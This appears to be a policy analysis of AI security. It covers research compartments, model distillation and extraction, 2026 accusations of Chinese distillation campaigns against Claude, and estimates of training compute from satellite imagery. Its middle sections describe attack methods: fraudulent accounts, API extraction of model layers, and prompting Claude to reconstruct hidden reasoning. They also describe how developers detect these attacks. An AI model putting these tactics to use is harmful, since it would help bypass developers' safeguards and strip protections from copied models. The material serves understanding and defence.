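| ISL1 | Amateurs | No special divisions | Monitoring of important devices; private AI systems for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices and messages; security training; exit procedures for leavers |
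| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements | Monitoring for unusual staff behaviour; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Most standard state operations | Encryption and operating systems keep compartments apart, even from privileged users | Offline networks; soundproofed rooms; strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | Most top-priority state operations, plausibly | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which also have separate suppliers | Isolated buildings; no remote work; living quarters on site |

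Suppose 100 researchers all know a developer's ten most important techniques, and each has a 1% chance of leaking what they know in a given year. The chance that any particular technique leaks is about 63%. If the developer divides the researchers into five groups of 20, and each group knows only a different pair of techniques, that chance falls to about 18%. The expected number of people who leak stays the same, but each gives away a fifth as much. The numbers are illustrative, and real leaks are not independent, but compartments can help in this way even when a developer cannot tell which employees are spies.

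Even the informal divisions of ISL2 might have limited the damage in 2023, when the hacker found technical details in a forum where staff discussed their work. At ISL3, software that tracks documents and blocks suspicious transfers would have made Ding's copying harder. Compartments would protect less against a recorder in an executive conference room, since executives need to discuss work from across the company. A developer would have to protect that room by controlling who can enter and searching it for devices.

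An AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may also show an employee material from a compartment that the employee cannot enter. At ISL4, RAND's benchmark bans coding assistants that run outside the local environment. Even a local assistant could expose material across compartments unless it had separate permissions for each one.

### Would rivals find the same ideas anyway?

A developer gains little by disrupting its research to protect insights if rivals soon rediscover most of them. Some rediscovery is likely, because competing researchers read the same papers, work on similar problems and sometimes move between companies. Once a product shows that an approach works, rivals can also concentrate on how to do it.

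The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the compute and budget, according to public reports that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. DeepSeek achieved this partly through its own algorithmic innovations, which protecting American secrets could not have prevented.

Discovering training techniques is expensive. DeepSeek put the cost of its final V3 training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, while analysts estimated that it had spent well over $500 million on hardware. The hardware had other uses, so the difference does not measure the cost of discovery, but it does show that the cost of the final run may reflect only a small part of the effort. A thief who obtains a working recipe can skip many failed experiments. Records of those failures are also valuable,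 because a rival can use them to avoid repeating the same experiments.

The rapid spread of earlier ideas is also weaker evidence for the objection than it looks. The transformer and RLHF spread widely after their inventors published them, so other developers did not have to rediscover them. RAND's eight-month halving time covers years in which companies shared much more of their research, and it doesn't measure how quickly a rival would find a technique that its inventor kept secret.

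Known examples make rediscovery look more common than it is. Outsiders learn of an independent discovery when two companies reveal the same idea, but they cannot count the techniques that only one company knows and keeps secret.

The objection is strongest for ideas that are visible in a product or that many researchers are already pursuing. It is much weaker for a training trick that leaves no outward sign, or for a large collection of small improvements. A rival might find any one of those within months but still take years to assemble the full set.

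### What compartmentalisation costs research

ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice and should cost little. ISL3 starts to restrict daily work, though defence contractors already operate under similar rules. ISL4 and ISL5 would change AI researchers' lives. Staff might have to report personal relationships, submit publications and social media posts for review, and stop working from home. ISL5 adds government-style vetting and travel limits. The buildings and vetting systems could take years to set up, so a developer could not introduce them quickly after discovering a spy.

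The biggest drawback of dividing research into compartments may be that researchers miss ideas. A person working on data might solve a problem in reinforcement learning after a casual conversation, but compartments are meant to prevent such conversations. They also reduce the number of colleagues who can spot a mistake, and two teams may waste computing time on the same failed experiment. These losses are hard to measure because a developer can't easily count discoveries that did not happen.

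RAND's experts generally accepted that strict protection would be expensive and that there was a security need for it, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the cost. They were more sharply split over physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

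Whether strict compartments protect a developer's lead depends on how much they slow its research. As a rough example, suppose the theft of an important insight would give a rival nine months of progress, and strict compartments would cut the yearly chance of such a theft from 30% to 10%. They would then preserve an average of 1.8 months of the developer's lead each year. If they slowed research by more than 15%, the developer would be worse off, because it would lose more than 1.8 months of its own progress. The possibility of independent rediscovery further weakens the case for strict compartments, because the rival's gain from a theft shrinks once it would have found the insight anyway, while the developer's lost research accumulates.

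This makes ISL4 or ISL5 hard to justify for everything a laboratory knows. They are easier to justify for a few techniques that save a great deal of compute, leave no visible sign in the product and are unlikely to occur to a rival soon, especially if only a small team needs them. A developer still has to identify those techniques, and may have to do so before it knows how well they work.

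## Copying a model by collecting its answers

When a developer sells access to a model, a competitor can collect the model's answers for distillation without entering the developer's network or recruiting its staff. Model extraction also involves sending questions through the API, but it aims to recover part of the model itself.

Someone who distills a model gets only the text it produces, and still needs another model capable of learning from that text. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that distillation can shorten or replace some phases of training, but nobody can steal an entire model this way. Toner heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

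### Why a student learns from a teacher

Researchers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. The student learns to predict the teacher's answers as it learned to predict ordinary text in pretraining. Over many examples, it picks up habits that the answers share, such as testing a program before declaring it finished, and can apply those habits to questions that nobody asked the teacher.

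A strong teacher model can write a worked solution to a hard question in seconds or minutes. Good answers to such questions are expensive to get in other ways. Human experts can write them, but slowly. A model that learns by trial and error gets no reward until it produces a correct answer, and it may fail hundreds of times first.

Google researchers developed the original form of distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition. Their student model was trained on the probability that the teacher model gave to every possible answer. If a teacher rates a picture 90% likely to be a dog, 9% a wolf and almost certainly not a lorry, the student also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like lorries. Customers of a language model usually receive only the words, so distilling a rival's model now mostly means using it to write training data, as Toner points out.

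Reasoning traces are more useful to a student model than answers alone. If a maths problem has a whole-number answer between 0 and 999, the answer carries at most about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,000), and the student could memorise it without learning any mathematics. A trace for the same problem might run to 2,000 tokens, each an example of what to do next given the steps so far. It can show which method to try and when to abandon it. Software can still use the bare answer to check the student's own attempts during reinforcement learning, but that helps little if the student never gets close.

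The student can learn from the trace as long as its steps work when the student follows them, even if the trace doesn't faithfully record how the teacher reached its answer.

### What extraction has recovered

The best-known extraction result is from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in API fees. This layer converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. The recovered layers matched the originals except for a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the models' output.

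The researchers also found each model's width, which is how many numbers it uses to represent each token internally. Ada's width was 1,024 and Babbage's was 2,048. They found the width of the much more widely used GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. They warned the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

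Babbage's last layer, which covers a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, holds roughly 100 million numbers. Those numbers are the developer's property, but nobody could run the model with them alone, because the layers that do most of the processing stayed hidden. The result matters more because it shows that an API can reveal internal details its owner thought were private. American officials often accuse Chinese companies of "extracting" capabilities, but the conduct they describe is distillation.

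### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026, it accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with the model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers reached Claude through commercial services that resell access to American models, and one of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

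MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, about four-fifths of the total, and mainly targeted Claude's skill at coding and using software tools. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had over 3.4 million exchanges on a wider range of tasks, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had just over 150,000, or less than 1%. Some of its requests asked Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, which would let DeepSeek use the grades as rewards in its reinforcement learning. Others asked for versions of politically sensitive answers that would pass censorship.

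Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It also says that it traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that it caught the MiniMax campaign in progress and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Some of these details would be hard to invent, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. The totals also depend on how well it separated distillation requests from those of unrelated customers, because the resellers mixed the two.

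OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House Select Committee on China that month. It said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from American models automatically and had disguised their traffic through third parties to get around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google also reported attempts against Gemini. Similar reports from three companies are better evidence than a report from one, although all three compete with the firms they accuse. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

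Later allegations involved larger numbers. In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude (Ofonagoro, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, 2026). By September, it had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The ClawBeat article also mentions stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys.

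The US government backed the accusations on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies named in February. They say the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but do not allege that it ordered them.

The advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The dozen include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, many months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, and the agencies may have meant those updates, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period. This doesn't refute the broader accusation, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's account of which models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3.

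China's government rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning dismissed "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to the state-run Global Times (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Neither reply, as reported, addressed the fraudulent accounts.

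The most specific rebuttal came from Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, in an earlier argument about the company's Kimi K3 model. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said Moonshot had drawn on Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop K3. Xia replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness record, according to a Chinese report, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (华尔街见闻). Researchers outside the company also pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

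Xia's timeline doesn't settle whether Moonshot trained on Fable's answers. Anthropic first launched Fable on 9 June, which leaves 36 days. That is far too short to build a frontier model from nothing, but long enough to add Fable's answers to the last stages of training. The K2 Team in Abu Dhabi completed all the later training of its largest model in 13.3 days. The public evidence doesn't settle the question either.

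### How much the answers could teach

The exchanges contain little data compared with what goes into a frontier model. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have given an average length for an exchange, so the table uses an assumed average of 2,000 tokens and compares the total with a pretraining set of 10 trillion tokens.

| Anthropic's allegation | Exchanges | Tokens, at 2,000 each | Share of 10 trillion |
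|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, February | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 0.003% |
| Moonshot, February | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 0.07% |
| MiniMax, February | 13 million | 26 billion | 0.26% |
| All three, February | 16 million | 32 billion | 0.32% |
| Alibaba, June | 28.8 million | 58 billion | 0.58% |
| Alibaba, September | 151 million | 302 billion | 3% |

Coding exchanges can be much longer than 2,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens each, the February total would rise to 160 billion tokens, or 1.6% of the pretraining set, though much of that would be code and instructions the distillers themselves had sent.

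This much text could not replace pretraining. A company would still need trillions of tokens from elsewhere to give its model broad knowledge, along with the chips and engineers for a large run. But distilled data are most useful later, when a developer is teaching a pretrained model particular skills, and a small set can improve the model considerably at that stage.

Two experiments from early 2025 suggest how much a model can gain from training on another model's answers. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces and answers from Google's Gemini. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 8 of 30 problems to 15. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compared distillation with reinforcement learning by applying each to the same 32-billion-parameter open model. The version trained by reinforcement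 learning scored 47% on the same competition, while the version trained on about 800,000 examples written with R1's help scored 72.6%.

The February campaigns collected about 20 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek used in that experiment. Even DeepSeek's small share of those exchanges was 150 times the size of the Gemini set. But both experiments used fairly small student models that were well behind their teachers, and tested them on mathematics with clear right answers. A company whose model is already close to Claude has less to learn from each reply.

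Measuring what distillation added to a model such as Kimi K3 would require training it twice, with and without the collected answers. Only Moonshot could do that, and it has little reason to publish the result. Just Security argues for sanctions in response to distillation, but concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much capability such a campaign produces.

Estimates of how much distillation helps differ widely. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Toner thinks it helps somewhat but is probably not the main reason Chinese developers keep up, because their scientists are innovative and have other ways of obtaining American know-how.

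Toner's view fits the public evidence best. The size of the campaigns shows that the companies wanted the data, but it is weak evidence that they relied on it, because answers are cheap. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 32 billion tokens would cost $480,000, and shared subscriptions could reduce that further. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would pay that much for a modest improvement.

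A distiller can't get the developer's unreleased models or the method that produced the teacher's skills. A student may learn to write code as Claude does without its developer learning how Anthropic taught Claude to do it. When a better Claude comes out, the distiller has to start collecting again, which may be why MiniMax switched models so quickly. The White House took a similar view in an April memo from Kratsios. Distilled models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to the summary in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but the copiers can't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

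A model trained on another model's answers may not inherit its safeguards. If the training data includes only helpful answers, it contains few examples of refusal. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude runs on Anthropic's servers, so it doesn't cover a copy running elsewhere. Anthropic warns that dangerous capabilities could spread this way without protections. The risk depends on which answers were collected. Answers about data analysis won't teach a model to design a pathogen, but programming skill is useful for hacking as well as for ordinary software.

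### Is distillation theft?

Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls the campaigns "theft via distillation", and many American officials use similar language. One argument for calling it theft is that the accused companies allegedly lied about their identity and location to obtain something the developer had refused to sell them. Another is that a developer will find it harder to earn back its heavy research spending from customers if a rival can reproduce the most valuable skills for the price of the answers. Toner adds that if distillation lets a company recreate a competitor's training data, that could conceivably count in law as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

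It is hard to say what the distiller stole, because the developer still has its model and, in most cases, somebody paid for the answers. The answers are not secret in any ordinary sense, since the developer sent them to the person who asked. Whether they qualify as trade secrets is a novel question, according to Just Security. Copyright is little help, because American law protects only works with a human author. In 2025 the policy expert Benjamin Jensen urged Congress to make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of its terms of service, which suggests that existing law does not clearly forbid it. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) notes that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation.

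OpenAI, Google and Anthropic object to companies using their models' answers to build rival products, which their terms of service forbid. Other kinds of distillation are widely accepted. Google distils its own large Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions, and DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly lets others distil it. Academics often train models on the outputs of commercial ones, and Toner says most people in the field accept this as long as the result won't compete with the original.

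Critics answer that these developers took other people's work first. They trained their models on text from across the internet, sometimes against the wishes of the sites and authors. When the February accusations were mocked online, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and had faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. Elon Musk, whose own company competes with Anthropic, called it "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, others suspected that Anthropic had a commercial motive and wanted tighter regulation of its Chinese competitors.

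Just Security replies that the two cases differ because the distillers used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts and because American courts can hold American developers to account for copyright infringement. It also argues that the government has a national security interest in keeping these capabilities out of Chinese military systems, whatever the developers did. The point about fraud is good. The security argument may justify a government response, but it doesn't help show whether distillation is theft, since a state could have the same interest in stopping a lawful sale.

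The charge that American developers are hypocrites doesn't excuse the distillers either. An author whose book Anthropic pirated has a claim against Anthropic, but that gives DeepSeek no right to Claude. The charge does weaken any general principle that learning from someone else's output without permission is stealing, because the American developers would have trouble following it themselves.

"Theft" is therefore the wrong word for distillation, though it may describe some of the related conduct. A company that openly buys answers and trains a competing model on them is breaking a contract. If it uses false identities to get past a ban, it may also be committing fraud or breaking the US law against unauthorised access to computers. Paying with a stolen credit card is theft from the cardholder, but even if every accusation is true, none of these acts amounts to taking Claude itself.

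### How developers try to stop it

A developer can't stop customers from reading the answers they pay for, so it tries to keep distillers out, spot them early and make the answers they collect less useful.

Account checks are the first defence. After the February campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, the types that distillers had exploited most often. These checks make each false account harder to obtain, but resellers quickly replace banned accounts, and some of their customers are legitimate users rather than distillers.

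Detection relies on patterns across accounts. The February total averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are more suspicious. Anthropic has built classifiers to find such patterns, including attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning for use as training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as their plan allows.

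Distillers are rare among a popular model's users, so even an accurate detector can flag mostly legitimate customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to distillers, and a detector catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 22,800 distillers and almost 100,000 legitimate customers, who would make up more than four in five of the flagged accounts. A developer therefore can't simply ban everyone who looks suspicious. Toner warns that stricter measures could get in the way of normal business.

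This also complicates the agencies' recommendation to subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive so that they are less useful as training data. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could get worse answers without knowing why. The agencies also report that distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards meant to make answers less useful for distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers.

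A developer can hide the model's reasoning trace, which is the most useful part of the output for training a copy. OpenAI did this with its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. It showed users a summary instead of the full trace and cited competitive advantage as one reason. Such a summary shows roughly how the model approached a problem but omits most of the steps that a student model would learn from. Hiding the trace also makes it harder for honest users to find where an answer went wrong.

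Distillers have looked for ways around this. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The reconstruction may omit the original's false starts, but a student model can still learn from it. Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security firm Xint had found a flaw that let them move reasoning traces between OpenAI's models, which could make distillation cheaper.

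Hiding a model's reasoning protects it less when the model works as an agent. An agent that edits files or runs programs on a customer's computer has to send its instructions there, and the customer can record each one. The customer can then see much of how the model tackles a long task, even if the reasoning never leaves the developer's servers. The MiniMax campaign mainly targeted coding and tool use, and a developer can't hide those actions from customers while still selling the service.

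Companies can also warn one another. A distiller who spreads requests across several developers and cloud platforms may look unremarkable to each of them, so Anthropic shares technical signs of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. The agencies want such exchanges to include services that resell access to many models. A warning can help another company recognise a campaign, but the distiller still has the answers already saved.

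## Estimating training capacity and progress from public evidence

A rival can learn something about a developer's training runs without stealing anything or even opening an account. Satellites photograph data centres, local governments publish building permits, and journalists report on companies' plans. How much this helps depends on which of four questions the rival is asking:

- How much computing capacity exists?
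- Does anyone use that capacity to train models?
- How much computation did one training run use?
- How good is the resulting model?

Public evidence supports fairly good estimates of training capacity but poor estimates of other things, such as the size of a particular run. Mistakes often come from inferring a run's size from capacity, or inferring how much computation went into a model from its quality.

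### From a satellite photograph to a number of chips

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which data centres remove with large machines. These usually stand outside or on the roof, where satellites can photograph them. The research organisation Epoch AI has used such images to build a public directory of large AI data centres. According to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (Epoch AI, 2025), the directory started with 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

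Epoch AI describes how it gets from a photograph to a number of chips:

1. It finds a site through news, company announcements or permits, and looks for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three.
2. It identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
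3. It divides that figure by an allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power, which is the electricity available to the computing equipment.
4. It compares the result with other evidence. Air-quality permits, for example, often list the number and size of the backup generators.
5. It works out which chips the site probably uses from who owns it and when it opened, and divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server.
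6. It multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format, and divides by the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

As an example of the fifth step, a standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which brings the total to about 1,450 watts per chip. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s.

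The cooling estimates can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a known number of chips, its model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. However, it had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which for an estimate of 100 megawatts is a range of about 71 to 140 megawatts.

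Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some standard Amazon buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips. Estimates of the chip count are also less certain than estimates of power, because Epoch AI usually has to infer the type of chip.

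Capacity estimates are better when they draw on several sources. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Permits show what a company plans to build, but those plans can change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that satellite images provide an independent check on both permits and company statements.

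Epoch AI estimated in December 2026 that the directory covered 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The directory could miss a great deal of a company's capacity, especially if that capacity is spread over many small sites.

### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

China publishes less about its data centres than the United States does, so its sites are a harder test of the method. *Huawei Horinger*, an Epoch AI directory entry updated on 6 November 2026, estimates that a site in Hohhot, Inner Mongolia, where Huawei owns the chips, has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

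| Date | What Epoch AI saw or learned | Estimated total in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins after an official ceremony | None |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 is complete and some cooling fans are turning | 42 megawatts; 19,000 H100-equivalents |
| 5 March 2026 | Building 4 has cooling towers, but no water vapour above them, and a crane still stands over it | Unchanged |
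| 12 May 2026 | Building 4's fans are turning and cars are parked in front | 87 megawatts; 41,000 H100-equivalents |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 is complete and some fans are turning | 170 megawatts; 81,000 H100-equivalents |

Epoch AI can tell that a fan is turning because a satellite records different colours a fraction of a second apart, so moving blades leave coloured smears in the image. Water vapour above a tower also suggests that the cooling is working. Epoch AI leaves out the site's northern zone because that zone lacks the cooling that AI chips would need.

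Some of the assumptions behind the estimate do not come from the photographs. Epoch AI infers that the buildings hold Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. It also assumes that about 76% of the rack space is in use, a figure reported for the wider Horinger area. The site would have about 53,000 H100-equivalents if half the racks were full, and about 107,000 if all of them were. Epoch AI calculates the entry's estimated cost of $6.4 billion by multiplying the power by a standard cost per watt, so the cost is not separate evidence.

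The entry gives good reason to think that Huawei has a large AI data centre in operation and that its capacity roughly quadrupled between June 2025 and August 2026. It is much weaker evidence about training. Turning fans show that the chips are producing heat, but chips also produce heat when they run models for customers. Huawei could also rent the chips out, so its ownership doesn't establish whose models run on them. Epoch AI has the same difficulty in the United States, where developers' deals to rent capacity at particular sites are often secret. A site's power draw may offer more clues, because training models and serving them to customers can use power in different patterns.

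### Why capacity does not show the size of a run

Four numbers determine how much computation a training run uses:

*training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time*

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and recovering from failures.

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers have commonly used for training. If 100,000 H100s run at 40% utilisation for 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform about 10²⁶ operations (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million).

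Satellite imagery can help estimate only the first two numbers. The others depend on decisions inside the company and can change the result much more than an error in the cooling estimate can.

| How the owner uses the same 100,000 H100s | Training compute |
|---|---|
| All of them for 30 days, in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| All of them for 30 days, in 8-bit arithmetic | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| All of them for 90 days, in 16-bit arithmetic | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
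| A tenth of them for 30 days, in 16-bit arithmetic | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| All of them to serve customers | None |

The table assumes 40% utilisation throughout. Even without the last row, the largest figure is 30 times the smallest.

Capacity sets an upper limit on the computation in a training run but no lower limit, because the owner may not be training anything. These chips could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, even at full speed in 8-bit arithmetic without interruption. A developer can exceed that limit by linking several sites.

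By the same formula, Horinger could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 30 days at its 8-bit peak and 40% utilisation, or about half that in 16-bit arithmetic. Huawei or a tenant could therefore do a run of around 10²⁶ operations there in roughly a month, though the estimate doesn't show whether anyone has.

Anthropic is a clearer example of the gap between capacity and use. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the site Amazon was building for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, to reach 1 gigawatt of total power in January 2026. Based on typical figures for Amazon's chips, a site that size could perform about 10²⁷ operations in a month at 40% utilisation. Anthropic later disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than a tenth as many operations to train.

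Total spending is also a poor guide to the size of a single training run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run in the worked example would cost $144 million, or about 1.4% of that. The rest would cover serving customers, experiments, failed runs and other computing.

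Outsiders have to estimate how a developer divides up this capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five leading developers and separates what each one uses from what it owns, since some rent most of the capacity they use. But in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it has no great estimate for each company. It also concludes that most of the world's AI computing capacity probably doesn't go to frontier developers, so a newly discovered data centre is more likely than not to be used for something else.

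### How outside estimates of Claude held up

Developers rarely reveal how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders seldom find out whether their estimates were right. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10²⁶ operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. Many of these models used far less, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. The total includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

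Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. The threshold is of limited use for checking estimates, because it doesn't show how many operations any one model used.

Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes such estimates, checked an earlier guess in the same discussion that Anthropic first trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Nesov now thinks the disclosure probably covers Opus 4.5 to 4.8, which would make the guess more than three times too high.

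A common rule of thumb, that training takes about six operations per token for each active parameter, shows how this happened. Active parameters are those the model uses to process a given token. Applying the rule to the assumptions Nesov describes gives almost exactly the original guess, and a revised guess below Anthropic's threshold.

| Assumption about the Opus 4 models | Original guess | Revised guess |
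|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Capacity needed | About 50,000 H100s | About 25,000 H100s |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Nesov's estimate of the model's size depended partly on what Anthropic charged for it. Assuming a plausible profit margin, the price of a token roughly indicates what it costs to produce, and therefore how large the model is. Nesov assumed that Anthropic's chips reached 60% to 70% of their potential when serving customers. At a lower figure, such as 40%, a model of any given size would cost more to run per token, so the same price would imply a smaller model.

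An error in model size also has a squared effect on the compute estimate, because estimators usually assume that a developer trains a larger model on proportionally more text. Here the larger size alone would have doubled the estimate, and the higher number of tokens per parameter doubled it again.

Nesov's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's disclosure, and other combinations would fit just as well. For example, a model could have the original 650 billion active parameters if Anthropic had trained it on less text.

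Anthropic had corrected an outside estimate before. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, reported that the company contacted him about an article on its new models (quoted in Willison, 2025). It told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour, $30 million would pay for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold.

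The disclosure doesn't refute every high estimate. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI*, another LessWrong post, used the training-compute formula to estimate 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for Claude Mythos, assuming that Anthropic had used 300 megawatts of its capacity for three months at 40% utilisation. Anthropic said only that "most" of its 2026 models stayed under 10²⁶, and Nesov thinks that Mythos and the related Fable models may have exceeded that level. The estimate could therefore be right, but the 300 megawatts are a guess about how Anthropic divided up its computers, which photographs can't confirm.

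Better training methods probably explain much of the overestimation. Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. If efficiency improves about sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer can match last year's model with about a sixth of the compute. An outsider who estimated a new model's compute from its performance, assuming last year's methods, would then overestimate it about sixfold.

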